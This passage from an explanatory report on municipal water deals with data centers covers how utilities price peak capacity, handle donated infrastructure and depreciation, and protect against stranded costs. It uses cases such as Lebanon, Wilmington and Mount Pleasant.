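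A charge for reserved capacity would solve this problem, because Meta would pay for its 8 MGD even in months when it used little water. Neither ENR nor the state's assessment mentions such a charge, a deposit from Meta or a minimum purchase. A deposit alone wouldn't necessarily be enough. If it equaled a tenth of Meta's $270 million share, it could hold the company's place in the system, but the utilities would still need to recover more than $240 million from later bills. The strength of Meta's promise depends on whether "full cost" includes the capacity it reserves, and for how long it must keep paying. (What happens to the loans if it stops is a separate question.)

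Lebanon has one advantage over Botetourt, which is that its utility can identify the new supply, measure each customer's share and set a price before the water arrives. In Botetourt, the data center would use the old reservoir, and everyone else would depend partly on a new source that nobody has chosen yet. That makes it harder to show that Google should pay for the new source, even though Google's expansion would create the need for it.

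### Leak repair and Amazon's pledge in Louisiana

Bossier City, Louisiana, illustrates a third approach, recovering water that the system already treats but loses through leaks. A plant that treats 10 MGD and loses 17.5 percent, the same rate as The Dalles, would deliver 8.25 MGD to customers. If the utility cut its leaks in half, it could deliver another 0.875 MGD without pumping or treating more water. Building that much new capacity would cost about $9–35 million, at the $10–40 million per MGD that Han and colleagues use.

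Repairs free capacity on the hottest day too, and they can start immediately, without a new water right or a pipeline across several counties.

The savings have limits, though. Utilities often count water that faulty meters miss as "lost," along with unbilled uses such as firefighting. Replacing a faulty meter brings in more revenue but frees no water. Pipes also keep aging, so the utility has to keep repairing them. If it permanently allocates the recovered water to a data center and new leaks appear ten years later, other customers will face the shortage. And if a data center takes all the water that repairs recover, the next housing development may have to wait for a more expensive source.

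Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water systems in Louisiana. At $10–40 million per million gallons per day (MGD) of new capacity, the full amount would pay for 10–40 MGD, more than many towns use.

Bossier City would need a contract that lists the projects, sets a minimum payment and gives a completion date before it could rely on the money. The contract should also specify how much water the repairs must save, because a utility can spend a lot on old pipes without reducing its losses much. If Amazon receives capacity in return, the city would want proof of the savings before it allocates the water. Otherwise, it could owe Amazon more water each day than the repairs saved.

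The pledge also leaves open what counts as a public water system. Such a system could include a main that serves only Amazon's site, if the company donates the main to the city.

### A score for a deal's effect on capacity

Han and colleagues propose a measure that makes it easier to compare such offers, the Water Capacity Impact score:

**Water Capacity Impact = (capacity added − capacity allocated) / capacity available**

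"Added" is the capacity the company contributes, and "allocated" is what the utility reserves for it. "Available" is the utility's spare capacity before the deal. A score of zero means the company adds as much as it takes. A negative score shows what fraction of the spare capacity the town gives up, and at −1 the town has no spare capacity left for anyone else.

Suppose a town has 1 MGD available and allocates 0.4 MGD to a data center that adds no new supply. The score is (0 − 0.4) / 1, or −0.4, so the town loses 40 percent of the water it had available for growth. These are roughly the figures for Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania. With the municipal authority's more exact estimate of 0.91 MGD available, the score is −0.44. A city with 10 MGD available would score only −0.04 for the same data center. If the company paid for leak repairs that recovered 0.4 MGD, the score would be zero in either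 place.

A company can improve its score by reducing its peak demand. The tanks planned in Middlesex Township let the developer ask for a smaller allocation, which improves its score even though the tanks add nothing to the public system. Gifts that don't improve the water system, such as a recreation center, don't affect the score.

But the score depends on whether it includes capacity that the company didn't pay for. Lebanon is adding 25 MGD and allocating 8 MGD to Meta, so counting all the new capacity would give the town a positive score, even though public utilities are borrowing to build it. In Botetourt, a new 6 MGD source would offset Google's expansion from 2 to 8 MGD, but the county would pay for most of it. A score meant to judge a company's contribution should count as "added" only the capacity that the company pays for.

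Counting all treatment capacity as "available" can also be misleading. At Carvins Cove, the treatment plant has 10 MGD of capacity that the reservoir can't reliably supply, so including it would make an allocation to Google look safer than it is. Even a score based on the reservoir's safe yield would depend on the accuracy of that estimate, and a drought worse than any on record could reduce the yield. Timing also matters, because a company that takes 2 MGD in 2027 and adds 2 MGD in 2031 has a final score of zero even though the town has less capacity for four years.

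The score covers only water capacity, so a town would need a separate calculation for sewage. It also omits operating costs, which the town may have to pay even if the company donates enough capacity to score zero.

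## Who pays to run, repair and replace the system afterward?

A town covers those operating costs mainly through water bills, so the data center's share depends on how the utility sets its rates. EisnerAmper's *A City Within a Town* (2026), a guide for local officials from a US accounting and consulting firm, warns that utilities didn't design their current rates for customers this large. The firm sells rate studies and so stands to benefit from this warning, but the arithmetic supports it.

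### From yearly costs to a water bill

A utility's revenue requirement is the total it has to collect from customers in a year. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Revenue Requirement* lists four components for the city-owned utilities the commission regulates. Operation and maintenance covers running costs and repairs, with the cost of irregular jobs, such as repainting a water tower, spread over 10 to 20 years. Depreciation spreads the cost of a pipe or pump over its working life. Taxes include a payment the utility makes to its city in place of property tax. The last component is a return on the money the utility has invested, which pays the interest on its debt and helps fund new facilities.

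*Water Rates, Fees, and Charges*, a manual from the trade body AWWA, covers both this utility-basis approach and the cash-needs approach. Under the cash-needs approach, a utility adds up what it expects to spend that year on running costs, loan repayments, and any construction or savings it chooses to fund from rates. It leaves out depreciation, which isn't a cash expense. For works built with borrowed money, the loan repayments take the place of depreciation. Donated works have no loan, so a utility that looks only at its cash needs can easily collect nothing toward replacing them.

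The utility then divides the total among customer classes, such as households and industry. AWWA recommends cost-of-service rates, under which each class pays in proportion to what it costs to serve, though it accepts that utilities also have other considerations.

The base-extra capacity method is one standard way to divide a utility's costs among customer classes. Base costs are what the system would cost if everyone used water at a constant, average rate. Extra capacity costs are the added cost of serving the busiest day and the busiest hour. The utility allocates base costs according to how much water each class uses, and extra capacity costs according to how far each class's peak exceeds its average. It allocates meter and billing costs separately because they depend on the number of customers. The *Water Cost of Service Study* (2021) from California's Carlsbad Municipal Water District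 uses separate factors for the maximum day and the maximum hour. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *Building Better Water Rates for an Uncertain World* (2024) describes the other traditional method, commodity-demand, which separates costs that vary with total volume from costs that vary with peak use.

### Why a price per gallon undercharges for the peak

As with Meta in Lebanon, charging only by the gallon undercharges a customer with a high peaking factor, because it recovers the cost of extra capacity according to total volume rather than peak use. Data centers in warm places can have very high peaking factors. Microsoft says that in Georgia it cools with outside air for about 85 percent of the year and evaporates water on the hottest 55 days or so. If a site used all its cooling water on those days, its average daily use on them would be 6.6 times its daily average for the year, and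 its use on the hottest day would be higher still. Microsoft also says that it pays for water "like any other water customer" and doesn't pass its costs on to others. Both statements can be true only if local rates charge for peak use or the company has paid for its peak capacity in some other way.

Putting data centers in the same rate class as factories hides how high their peak demand is relative to their average use. Suppose the factories in an industrial class average 3 million gallons a day (MGD) and peak at 4.5, while one data center averages 1 MGD and also peaks at 4.5. The class's peak is then 2.25 times its average, which looks ordinary. The data center causes half of that peak but buys only a quarter of the water, so with a single price per gallon it pays a quarter of the class's costs. A separate class for data centers would assign them the costs of their own peak.

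A demand charge corrects the price for each customer. The customer pays a monthly fee for each gallon per day of peak capacity, plus a lower price for the water itself. The utility can base the fee on the highest use it measures or on the capacity it has reserved. Measured use is easier to defend to the customer, but revenue then falls after a cool summer even though the utility has kept the same plant ready. It also requires daily readings, and a meter that someone reads once a month can't show a peak day. A charge on reserved capacity avoids both problems, and gives companies a reason not to reserve more than they need. (Minimum payments for water are a separate protection.)

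### What a gift does to the accounts

Donated infrastructure looks free because it brings the utility no debt. The utility records it as an asset, and regulated utilities offset that asset with a credit called contributions in aid of construction. Course slides from the MSU Institute of Public Utilities (2025) list this credit alongside a utility's liabilities, although the utility normally doesn't have to repay it.

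Running costs begin at once. Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), a plan by three public water providers in Georgia, has unusually useful figures because it estimates both what new sewage plants would cost to build and what they would cost over 20 years.

| Planned project | Construction | Total over 20 years | Construction as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside sewage plant, 2 MGD | $56 million | $76 million | 74% |
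| Yellow River expansion, 2.2 MGD | $61 million | $83 million | 73% |
| A. Scott Emmons expansion, 2.5 MGD | $70 million | $112 million | 63% |
| Industrial recycling plant expansion, 3.4 MGD | $71 million | $128 million | 55% |

The total includes operation, maintenance and new equipment, which the planners expect to buy about every 15 years. A company that donated the recycling expansion would cover little more than half of its cost over two decades. Recycling costs the most to run, probably because it forces water through fine membranes. Utilities should therefore be most careful about accepting a recycling plant without an operating agreement.

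Donated infrastructure can also raise a utility's taxes. Wisconsin's formula for the payment to the city uses the gross book value of the utility's plant and states no exception for donated works. If a utility recorded a $30 million gift at full value and the tax rate was 1.5 percent, its customers would pay the city another $450,000 a year unless the council agreed to take less.

### Can the utility charge for replacement?

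Courts disagree on whether a utility may include depreciation on donated infrastructure in its rates, because they disagree on what depreciation is for. If it repays the utility for money it has invested, a utility that got its pipes for free has nothing to recover. If it pays to replace worn-out pipes, it doesn't matter who paid for the first ones.

Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in *Public Service Commission v. Dewitt Water District* (Wintersheimer, 1986) that public utilities can charge for depreciation on works paid for by federal grants and customers' connection fees. The state's regulator had refused to let three small water districts do this. In one district, such works made up 64 percent of the system. The court found the refusal unlawful because all of a district's pipes wear out and state law requires rates that provide for renewal. It limited the ruling to public utilities, which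 have no shareholders and are in effect owned by the people who pay the bills.

The state's attorney general had objected that customers would pay twice for the same pipes. That objection is reasonable if the money goes to shareholders, but not if a public utility spends it on new pipes. The objection resembles the argument for the clause in The Dalles that exempts Google from capital charges on the works it donated.

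Private utilities have had less success. In *Princess Anne Utilities Corp. v. Commonwealth* (Carrico, 1971), a private sewer company in Virginia had received nearly all its works from land developers. It wanted to raise its charge from $12 to $28.50 a quarter, but the regulator cut the charge to $8. Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that the company couldn't earn a return on donated works, since homebuyers had already paid for them through the price of their houses. The court found "a sharp split of authority" on whether to allow depreciation, with good arguments on both sides, so it left the choice to the regulator, which had disallowed it. The Court of Appeals of North Carolina (1974) also upheld a refusal to allow depreciation, over one judge's dissent.

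When regulators don't let a private utility charge customers for depreciation on donated works, bills stay low while the works last. When the works wear out, the utility has to replace them with its own money, and customers then pay both depreciation and a return on that investment.

Who pays also depends on the state. Wisconsin allows even city-owned utilities a return only on works they financed themselves. Its formula also subtracts a liability for depreciation on donated works from before 2003, which suggests the state changed its treatment of depreciation that year. A city council that sets its own rates can usually charge for replacement. The greater risk is that it won't, because the cost is decades away but bills would rise now.

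### A worked example

Suppose a company donates infrastructure that cost $30 million and will last 50 years. The utility spends $600,000 a year to run it and should set aside another $600,000 a year to replace it, for a total of $1.2 million a year. The utility's existing customers use an average of 4 million gallons a day (MGD) and 8 MGD at peak. The data center uses an average of 1 MGD and 4.5 MGD at peak.

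| How the utility divides the cost | Data center's share | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volume | 1 of 5 MGD, or 20% | $240,000 | $960,000 |
| By peak | 4.5 of 12.5 MGD, or 36% | $432,000 | $768,000 |
| To the data center alone | 100% | $1.2 million | Nothing |

The base-extra capacity method gives the same $432,000 if all the works are sized for the peak day. Average use is 40 percent of the peak, so $480,000 is base cost, and the data center pays a fifth of it, $96,000. The remaining $720,000 is for extra capacity. The data center's peak is 3.5 MGD above its average and everyone else's is 4 MGD above theirs, so the data center pays 3.5/7.5 of that, or $336,000. In practice, some running costs, such as electricity and chemicals, depend on volume. If half of the running costs do, the data center's share falls to $384,000.

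The example adds the two peaks together, which assumes they fall on the same day. If the data center used only 3 MGD on the town's busiest day, the combined peak would be 11 MGD and the data center's share would be 27 percent, about $327,000. But hot weather increases both cooling and lawn watering, so a utility would be taking a risk by counting on the peaks falling on different days.

Dividing the cost by peak is fair if the whole town needs the works. If only the data center needs them, even $432,000 is a subsidized price, because the other customers pay $768,000 a year for something they didn't need. The amounts are modest for each household. If the other 4 MGD all went to homes using 300 gallons a day each, it would supply about 13,300 homes. Charging the data center by peak instead of volume would then save each home $14 a year, and charging it the whole cost would save each home $72.

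The $600,000 for replacement is too low, though, because it ignores inflation. Newton County's planners assume that costs rise by 3.3 percent a year, the US average since 1914. At that rate, replacing the $30 million works would cost about $152 million in 50 years. Fixed savings of $600,000 a year would total $30 million, or about $74 million if they earned 3.3 percent interest. To have enough, the utility would have to increase its contribution every year as well as earn that interest. Utilities that base depreciation on the original price will fall short in the same way, even if they are allowed to collect all of it.

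### Operating costs in the deals on record

Few of the deals assign the running costs clearly, and fewer still deal with replacement.

| Place | Who runs the works | Who pays to run them | Who pays to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon | City | All customers through rates, including Google | Unclear; Google's exemption from capital charges on donated works lasts until about 2036 |
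| Quincy, Washington | City | Microsoft, through a monthly fee | Not stated |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | Water authority | No separate fee announced | Not stated |
| King George County, Virginia (draft) | Service authority | Developer repays the upkeep of the reclaimed-water pipe | Left to a later contract |
| Memphis, Tennessee (unfinished) | xAI | xAI | xAI, as the owner |

Quincy's arrangement protects other customers best. It is also the easiest to bill because Microsoft is so far the recycling plant's only user. In The Dalles, the donated pumps and tanks connect to a system that serves the whole city, so the utility needs a rate study to separate Google's costs.

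In Botetourt County, once the water authority owns the pumping stations that Google pays for, their electricity and repairs become part of the authority's ordinary costs. Google's share of those costs will depend on the authority's rates unless a later contract adds a separate fee.

Rates are harder to set for plants that recycle water than for ordinary plants. AWWA's *Rates & Finance* notes that utilities have no single standard way to set them, partly because recycling is part of both the water system and the sewer system. If a utility assigns most of the treatment cost to its sewer customers, reclaimed water will look cheap to a data center, and households will pay the difference on their sewer bills.

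### What has happened to household bills

Experts told Willson that the effect of AI's growth on household water bills is still unclear. Bills were already rising quickly, with the average US drinking water bill up 62 percent between 2015 and 2025, faster than inflation or household incomes (Lupiani, 2026, *Water bills jump 62% in a decade, outpacing inflation, new study says*). That average increase, about 5 percent a year, includes many towns without a data center, so a similar increase in a town with one isn't evidence that the data center raised bills.

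The data center company QTS owns a large campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The city's water bills were due to rise by 3 percent in September 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city water bills going up* (2026). That is below the national average for the past decade, but 95.5 WSB's *Fayetteville residents will soon see higher water bills* (2026) reports that increases will continue over five years.

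The QTS campus in Fayetteville used nearly 30 million gallons of water before it got a bill, according to *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026). The county's water system at first alleged that QTS had used unauthorized lines and owed $147,000, according to *Data Center in Fayetteville investigated for water usage* (Atlanta Tribune, 2026). If that sum covers the same water, it comes to about $4.90 per thousand gallons. A utility can't bill for a connection it doesn't know about, even if its rates are well designed.

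#### Newton County, Georgia

The most widely cited case of rising bills is Newton County, east of Atlanta, where Meta began building a data center in 2018. *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (Tan, New York Times, 2025) reported that water rates would rise by 33 percent over two years, compared with a usual 2 percent a year. The figure, which came from Blair Northen, mayor of the small town of Mansfield, is more than three times the national average increase over two years. The county's own plan suggests that Meta was only a small part of the reason.

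Newton County runs the main water treatment plant and sells water wholesale to Mansfield, the city of Covington, the Newton County Water and Sewerage Authority, neighboring Walton County and others. The Authority supplies Meta. Mansfield and Meta therefore both help pay when the county raises its wholesale price.

Meta uses about 10 percent of the county's daily water, according to Mike Hopkins, the Authority's director. The county's plan projected between 2 and 3 percent for 2025, with Meta's two data center sites using 0.39–0.52 MGD out of a total of 17.4–20.6 MGD. Hopkins was probably comparing Meta with the Authority's own customers, not with everyone who depends on the plant. Tan also reports that 6 MGD would exceed the county's entire daily use. That fits a total of about 5 MGD, of which Meta's half a million gallons would be 10 percent.

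The county is spending $125 million to expand the plant from 25 to 39.5 MGD by early 2027. The Covington News (2024) reported that Georgia's state revolving fund would finance the work. The Covington News also reported that water rates are being used to repay an earlier $25.8 million loan for the water system. Borrowing the whole $125 million for 20 years at 3 percent would cost the county about $8.4 million a year, or $1.15 per thousand gallons at a demand of 20 MGD. *Water authority, Covington to increase water rates*, an undated Covington News article, gives an older wholesale price of $1.77. Even if that price has since doubled, the expansion alone could account for most of a 33 percent increase.

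The plan makes it possible to separate some of the reasons for expanding:

- **An aging plant:** the expansion replaces a smaller plant in Covington that dates from 1947 and can treat 4.5 MGD. This accounts for nearly a third of the 14.5 MGD that the county is adding.
- **Population:** the county expects to grow from about 113,000 residents in 2020 to 147,000 in 2035.
- **Industry:** large new developments account for half to two-thirds of the growth in demand between 2025 and 2030, depending on the projection. Those with the largest expected demand in 2035 include an electric vehicle factory planned by Rivian, which had been delayed indefinitely when the county finished its plan, and a site called Baker Farm.
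- **Meta:** its use would grow by 0.48 MGD in the high projection, about 6 percent of the total increase. In the low projection it doesn't grow at all.

The plan lists only average use for each company, so Meta's share of the cost could be higher than its share of the growth. If the data centers peaked at 4.5 times their average, the additional 0.48 MGD would need about 2.2 MGD of capacity, or 15 percent of the expansion. Other customers would bear some of that cost if Meta paid only by volume, but most of the increase would still have other causes. The plan doesn't identify the industry of Baker Farm, which would use 2.5 MGD, more than twice as much water as Meta. If Baker Farm is a data center, data centers' share would be much larger.

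Regulation has raised costs too. The county once increased its wholesale price by 18 cents per thousand gallons, partly to buy carbon to remove disinfection by-products that had exceeded legal limits. According to the plan, tighter rules on PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals, are also likely to make sewage sludge harder to dispose of.

Tan's article also warns that the county could run short of water by 2030. That is the plan's pessimistic case, in which industry uses everything it has asked for. The low projection shows no shortfall until 2045. But even the pessimistic case may underestimate demand from data centers, since nine more companies had applied to build them by mid-2025. Some wanted as much as 6 MGD, or 41 percent of the new capacity, and Hopkins told Tan, "We just don't have the water."

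The dry taps in the article's title belong to Beverly and Jeff Morris, who have a private well 1,000 feet from Meta's site. They have spent $5,000 on water problems that began after construction started. Meta commissioned a study and said the data center was unlikely to have affected the groundwater. Nobody tested the well before construction, so the cause remains uncertain. The Morrises' problems are unrelated to the 33 percent increase because they don't buy municipal water.

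### When a data center lowers other people's bills

A large new customer can lower household bills by sharing a system's fixed costs, as the projections for The Dalles showed, but the saving easily disappears. Suppose a town sells 4 MGD, has fixed costs of $8 million a year, and spends another $1 on every thousand gallons. A data center then buys 1 MGD at the same price as everyone else. New capacity costs $20 million per MGD to build, lasts 50 years, and costs 2 percent of the construction price to run each year. The town can borrow for 30 years at 4 percent.

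| What the data center needs | New fixed cost per year | Price per thousand gallons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | $6.48 | None |
| Spare capacity only | None | $5.38 | −17% |
| 1.5 MGD of new capacity; town borrows | $2.3 million | $6.66 | +3% |
| 4.5 MGD of new capacity; town borrows | $7.0 million | $9.22 | +42% |
| 4.5 MGD, donated; town doesn't save for replacement | $1.8 million | $6.37 | −2% |
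| 4.5 MGD, donated; town saves for replacement | $3.6 million | $7.36 | +14% |

The data center buys the same amount of water in each case, so the results differ only because of its peak demand and who pays for the capacity. If the town has spare capacity, everyone gains, at least until the town grows and has to build sooner than it otherwise would. A data center with a peaking factor of 1.5, like a factory's, roughly covers its costs even if the town borrows, but one with a factor of 4.5 falls far short.

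Donated capacity would solve this only for the first few years. Bills fall by 2 percent and the town has no debt, but it has taken on $90 million of works that will wear out. If it starts saving to replace them, bills rise by 14 percent before inflation.

If a demand charge recovered the whole $3.6 million from the data center, the price for other customers would fall back to $5.38, the same as if the town had had spare capacity. The data center would pay about $9.90 more per thousand gallons than other customers, because it would be paying for 4.5 MGD of capacity and using 1 MGD on average.

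## What happens if the data center uses less water than planned, or leaves?

A demand charge protects other customers only while the data center is there to pay it. If the company closes the site, or stays but needs less water, the utility still has to repay any money it borrowed. A stranded cost is money still owed on infrastructure that the intended customer no longer needs or pays for.

### How a cost becomes stranded

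Pipes and treatment plants last about 50 years, and utilities often repay the debt on them over 30. Water contracts with data centers run for 15 or 20 years, and an operator can change its cooling sooner, when it replaces its servers. Utilities must repay the debt whatever the customer does. Lebanon's utilities, for example, would still owe their state loans if Meta left. A utility that has sold revenue bonds has usually promised investors that it will raise rates if its income falls short.

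Suppose a utility with 10,000 households borrows $100 million at 4 percent over 30 years to serve a data center. It owes about $5.8 million a year and sets the data center's price per gallon to recover all of it.

| What happens | Data center pays toward the debt per year | Left for other customers | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses as much water as planned | $5.8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
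| It switches to dry cooling, with no minimum payment | $0.7 million | $5.1 million | $510 |
| It switches to dry cooling, with a minimum payment for half the debt | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | $290 |
| It leaves, and the contract requires no further payment | Nothing | $5.8 million | $580 |

The second row uses Han and colleagues' estimate that dry coolers with a summer spray cut average water use by seven-eighths. The company hasn't left or broken its contract, and it still expects water on the hottest days. Such a drop in use is probably a more common risk than departure, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on a campus has good reason to stay.

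The utility's debt falls slowly at first because the early payments on a loan are mostly interest. After 15 years, halfway through the loan, the utility in the example still owes $64 million, or about $6,400 per household. After 20 years, when many contracts end, it owes $47 million.

A customer can also stay and find its water elsewhere. Under the City of Hermiston's *Water and Wastewater Service Agreement* (2023), a draft contract with Amazon in Oregon, Amazon would give up its city connection for cooling water once another supply arrives. That may suit a city that is short of water, but a city that borrowed to provide the connection would lose the same revenue as if the company had left.

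Unused capacity is a loss only if nobody else needs it. A growing town can sell it to the next housing development. In a shrinking town, the remaining customers pay for the unused capacity, and the oversized mains need more flushing because water that sits too long loses its chlorine.

### What each protection covers

The simplest protection is for the company to pay before construction starts, so the utility doesn't have to borrow. In Trenton, Ohio, the developer Prologis had paid about $2.5 million to the water utility and $210,400 for sewer capacity by July 2026, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). In November the city's voters banned data centers, which puts the half-built project in doubt, as Nissley reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). If the project ends, the utility won't have to collect the money from Prologis, though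 Prologis might sue to get it back. Early payment also may not cover cost overruns, and the utility usually still has to run and replace the infrastructure.

Building in stages limits how much the utility can lose at once. Amazon's supply in Hermiston comes in phases, and the City of Hermiston's *Water and Sewer Service Agreement* sets the first at up to 1.08 million gallons a day, delivered over 12 hours a day. Staging works well for treatment plants, which a utility can expand one unit at a time, but less well for pipes. Digging a second trench costs nearly as much as the first, so engineers tend to lay a large pipe at the start.

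If the utility does borrow, it can ask for a take-or-pay term, which makes the customer pay for a minimum volume or capacity even if it uses less. Like a demand charge, the minimum should be based on capacity. In central Ohio, the utility Del-Co would have to hold peak capacity all year for a proposed Amazon data center that needs cooling water on an estimated 86 days, Knox Pages reported. A minimum based on average use over the year would cover at most about 24 percent of that capacity.

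Take-or-pay obligations also end when the contract ends. In the example, even if the minimum charge covered the full debt payment every year for 20 years, other customers would still have to pay the remaining ten annual payments, a total of $58 million.

A termination fee applies when a company leaves early. The safest fee equals the remaining debt, which would be $64 million in year 15 of the example. A flat fee of one year's payment would cover less than a tenth of that. US courts may refuse to enforce a fee far above the utility's actual loss. A company that keeps its connection but hardly uses it may never owe the fee, so the contract should treat a large permanent cut in demand as a partial exit.

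The utility can also take back capacity the company doesn't use. In King George County, Virginia, the proposed water terms apply only if the first data center building connects within seven years of the water services agreement, according to News on the Neck. A deadline like this stops a developer from holding capacity indefinitely for a campus it may never build. But the freed capacity brings in money only if another customer wants it, and a company could connect one small building to keep its claim to the rest of the capacity.

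#### Why the signature may need a guarantee

Take-or-pay terms and termination fees bind the company that signs the contract, which is often a subsidiary. Google signed through Design LLC in The Dalles and Helio Capital in Botetourt County. A parent company generally isn't liable for a subsidiary's debts. A subsidiary created for one site may own little besides the land and buildings, and a lender may have first claim on those. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, it can usually reject a long-term water contract, and the utility must then claim its losses alongside other unsecured creditors. Some subsidiaries own more. Amazon Data Services, for example, presumably has assets beyond any one site, because it signs Amazon's contracts in both Oregon and Ohio.

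A parent-company guarantee makes the parent pay if the subsidiary doesn't. It can cover the whole debt, but the parent may dispute the claim in court for years. Many guarantees also have a cap, or end when the parent sells the site, which may be when the utility needs one. The guarantee's value depends on the parent's finances, so it offers less protection when the developer is a small company that hopes to find a tenant later.

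A letter of credit is faster. A bank promises to pay the utility on demand, up to a fixed sum, if the utility certifies that the company has defaulted. The bank normally has to pay even if the company is bankrupt or disputes the claim. But the company pays an annual fee for the letter, so it will want a small one. In the example, a letter for $5.8 million would cover the debt for one year. Letters of credit also tend to expire annually, and a utility can lose its protection if it doesn't notice that the letter wasn't renewed. The utility should have the right to draw the full sum if the bank won't renew.

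A letter of credit and a parent guarantee work best together, because the utility can draw on the letter of credit to pay its bills while it pursues the parent company for the rest. A utility should also check which losses its security covers. Helio's security covers at least the full cost of building the works in Botetourt County, which protects the water authority from being left with a half-finished pump station, but it wouldn't replace lost water sales ten years later.

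### Amazon's proposed agreement in Wilmington, Ohio

Amazon plans a $4 billion campus on 471 acres in Wilmington, Ohio. In November 2026, the city was considering a 20-year agreement that would reserve a large amount of water and sewer capacity for the campus. The agreement would also require Amazon to build infrastructure that the city would then own (Shakur, *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*, 2026).

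The Clinton County Port Authority, the local economic development agency, had already presented the works to the council in *Proposed CRA & Compensation Agreements* (2025). They include 3.5 miles of trunk sewer, 2.5 miles of water main and a 1-million-gallon water tower, at an estimated cost of $25 million. According to the agency's *Data Center FAQs* (2026), part of the new main would replace one that is failing, and the sewer would have room for development beyond Amazon's site. The city would therefore have some use for the works even if Amazon left.

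Because Amazon would pay for construction, Wilmington wouldn't be left repaying a $25 million debt if the data center used less water than planned or left. The city would still have to maintain the works and save for their replacement. If they last 50 years, those savings would have to be $500,000 a year before inflation. The agency says the city's population is likely to decline, so fewer households might share that cost.

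Wilmington already pays for water it doesn't use. It has a long-term contract with the state for 7 million gallons a day from Caesar Creek Reservoir and has never used half of that, even at its peak. In effect, the city is the customer in a take-or-pay deal. Amazon's purchases would help with a bill the city owes anyway, which is an advantage over a project that needs a new source.

The treatment plant is a tighter limit than the reservoir. Its permit allows 4 MGD and it produces 2.2 to 2.8 MGD on average, which leaves 1.2 to 1.8 MGD on an ordinary day. It has less to spare in hot weather, when Amazon's planned evaporative cooling will need the most water. In its FAQ, the Port Authority gives no volume for the campus but says it won't be the city's largest water user. Amazon could still reserve a large volume, which could leave Wilmington with plenty of reservoir water but no treatment capacity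 to promise a new factory.

WYSU (2025) reported that Amazon would pay the same rate as households, plus an additional fee for reserves. If "reserves" means reserved capacity, the fee could work like a demand charge. How well it protected the city would depend on its size and on whether Amazon had to pay it even in years of low water use. The January FAQ, which predates the proposed agreement, mentions no minimum purchase or exit payment.

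Whether Amazon can build at all is still in dispute. On July 14, a federal court ordered the city to redo key steps in the permitting process (Martinez-Smiley, *Federal judge*, 2026). By the end of November, the city had approved a plan and opponents had appealed (Christian, *We don't want to live here anymore*, 2026). The water agreement therefore needs to settle what happens to half-built works if the appeals succeed, since a partly built 3.5-mile sewer would be of little use.

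Lima, Ohio, has gone further with a similar deal. Its council voted 6–2 to sell water to an unnamed company's data center under a proposed 20-year agreement, according to WLIO's *Lima City Council approves water deal for American Township Data Center*. The company expects to use 5 million gallons a day and will invest $13.7 million in water infrastructure. Building that much new capacity would cost $50–200 million at the prices Han and colleagues use, so Lima must be selling mostly capacity it already has. If the company left, the city would lose a very large customer but have little new debt. Lima could take on more debt if it goes ahead with further projects to expand its capacity, because the company has promised only to contribute to them.

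### Mount Pleasant's water system for Foxconn

Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has already faced this problem with a factory. Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, planned to invest $10 billion in a plant there to make large television screens. Mount Pleasant buys its water from neighboring Racine's water utility, and in 2018 the two signed an agreement to expand the system for about $100 million. According to WisPolitics, the village would pay for the expansion with the property taxes from Foxconn's investment. The agreement also guaranteed the utility a certain amount of water revenue.

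Foxconn's plans shrank before construction began. In June 2018 it announced a recycling system that would limit its water use to 2.5 million gallons a day, and it switched to a plant for smaller screens. One analyst told PBS Wisconsin that such a plant would need far less water than the new infrastructure could apparently deliver. Racine awarded the first construction contracts a few days after the recycling announcement. If a contract had released each stage only after the customer confirmed its demand, both governments would have had a reason to stop and resize the infrastructure.

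Foxconn never built the planned factory. The revenue guarantee protected Racine's water customers as intended, but the guarantor was the village of Mount Pleasant, not Foxconn. The village had, in effect, accepted a take-or-pay contract on behalf of a company it didn't control. Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Charged For Foxconn Water Shortfall* describes how the village had to pay for water that Foxconn didn't buy. The outlet withdrew an earlier estimate that these payments could reach $35 million.

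Local governments also considered a memorandum to shift sewer capacity toward the project. Under its terms, the neighboring village of Caledonia would transfer 1 million gallons per day of unused sewer capacity to Mount Pleasant and prepay $4 million to use its sewers, according to WisPolitics. In return, Caledonia would get the right to use the upgraded system later. The transfer shows that towns can reassign capacity they don't need, but Mount Pleasant, which received it, soon needed less of it.

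#### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft later bought land intended for Foxconn and began building data centers, but the campus will use little of the pipes' capacity. It will use 8.4 million gallons a year, an average of about 23,000 a day, according to city records described in The Daily Reporter (2025). The same report gives a peak of 234,000 gallons a day. That is probably for the first phase, because Microsoft requested three times as much, 700,000 gallons a day. Even that request is 28 percent of Foxconn's reduced plan, and the average use is less than 1 percent of it.

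Cooling technology is part of the reason. Microsoft says its closed-loop design will save about 91 million liters (24 million gallons) of water a year in each data center, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is almost three times what the whole campus is expected to use. A utility that had planned its revenue around the older design would have lost most of that expected revenue before the first building opened.

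At $5 per thousand gallons, 8.4 million gallons would bring in $42,000 a year. Borrowing $100 million on the terms in the earlier example costs $5.8 million a year, so Microsoft's water bill can't come close to paying for a system that expensive.

If the company uses little water, its property taxes might still help pay off the construction cost, because the village tied that cost to property value rather than water sales. A fact sheet from the business group KABA (2025) puts the assessed value of the campus at $1.2 billion, up from $10 million in 2017. A tax of about 0.5 percent on the increase would raise $5.8 million a year. But the money also has other uses. For Microsoft's proposed expansion of 15 more data centers, early property taxes would go first to roads, utilities and other infrastructure, and only later to schools and local governments, according to Civic Media (2026).

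The recovery also depended on luck, because few towns with an empty industrial site can expect one of the world's richest companies to take it over. Microsoft's first data center was due to open in 2026, eight years after the water agreement.

Mount Pleasant can't freely sell the spare capacity either, because it doesn't run the utility. WPR reported that the village filed a formal complaint accusing Racine of unreasonably refusing to let new water mains connect to the system. A town that guarantees a utility's revenue needs the right to connect other customers. Otherwise, it may have to pay for unused water while new customers wait for service.

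## How do tax breaks change the value of a deal?

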